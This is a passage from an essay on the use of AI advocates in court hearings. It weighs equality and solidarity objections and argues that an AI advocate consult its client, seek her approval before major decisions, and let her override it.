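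The strongest objection to AI advocates is about equality, and it draws on Lind and Tyler's point about standing. If rich people bring lawyers to court and poor people bring software, the poor may reasonably conclude that the state doesn't think they are worth a person's time, even if the software argues well. The tenant's decision to use the software doesn't remove this worry, because it wasn't much of a choice if the only alternative was to have nobody.

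A human advocate also offers solidarity, which an AI perhaps can't. When a lawyer defends a man whom everyone despises, a member of the community publicly takes his side and accepts some of the hostility. An AI advocate has no standing in the community to risk. This matters a great deal to a person accused of a terrible crime, but less in a dispute over a boiler. Many clients would gladly give up the solidarity of a lawyer who has 200 other cases and may not have read their file for an AI advocate that has read it.

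The weight of the objection depends partly on who is offering the AI advocate. A government that uses one to justify not paying for lawyers is treating its poorer citizens as a cost to reduce. The objection has little force when a tenants' association offers one to people who would otherwise go to their hearings alone.

### Helping a person speak, or speaking instead

AI can do some or nearly all of the work of presenting a case. It can translate the tenant's words, explain the law to her, draft a statement that she then corrects, or suggest an answer while she stands before the judge. In each case she still speaks, and the judge can ask her what she meant. At the other extreme, a system could receive the landlord's claim, file a defence, answer the judge's questions and agree to a settlement while she is at work.

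The second arrangement might get her a better result. But if the judge asks why she stopped paying and the system answers, the judge learns what the system predicts she would say. The perfect machine that convicted the driver without hearing him had the same problem, but here her own advocate would make her presence unnecessary.

Human lawyers already speak for their clients, and few people think a court has failed to hear a defendant who let his lawyer do the talking. Anyone who objects to AI advocates simply because they speak in a person's place would have to object to human lawyers too. But a lawyer's client is usually in the room or has talked to the lawyer about what to say, and the lawyer has a duty to consult him on important decisions. An AI advocate could have the same duty. It might have to tell the tenant in plain words what she would be giving up, and get her approval, before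 it admitted a fact, dropped a defence or accepted an offer.

She would also need to be able to take over from the system. A court could let her interrupt, contradict or dismiss it at any point, and could treat its words as a draft until she adopts them. Dewald's avatar would have passed most of this test if he had told the judges what they were about to see, because it was delivering his own argument and he was there to answer questions.

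A fair hearing also requires someone to listen. Sargeant reports that in September 2025 a British tax judge disclosed that he had used an AI assistant to summarize the parties' documents but had made every evaluation himself. That may be a sensible use of a judge's time, but if the tenant's AI advocate writes her statement and the judge's AI assistant shortens it, the detail that mattered most to her could disappear without anyone deciding to leave it out. The more a court relies on machines to read what other machines have written, the more reason she has to insist on a few minutes to speak to the judge and get a reply.
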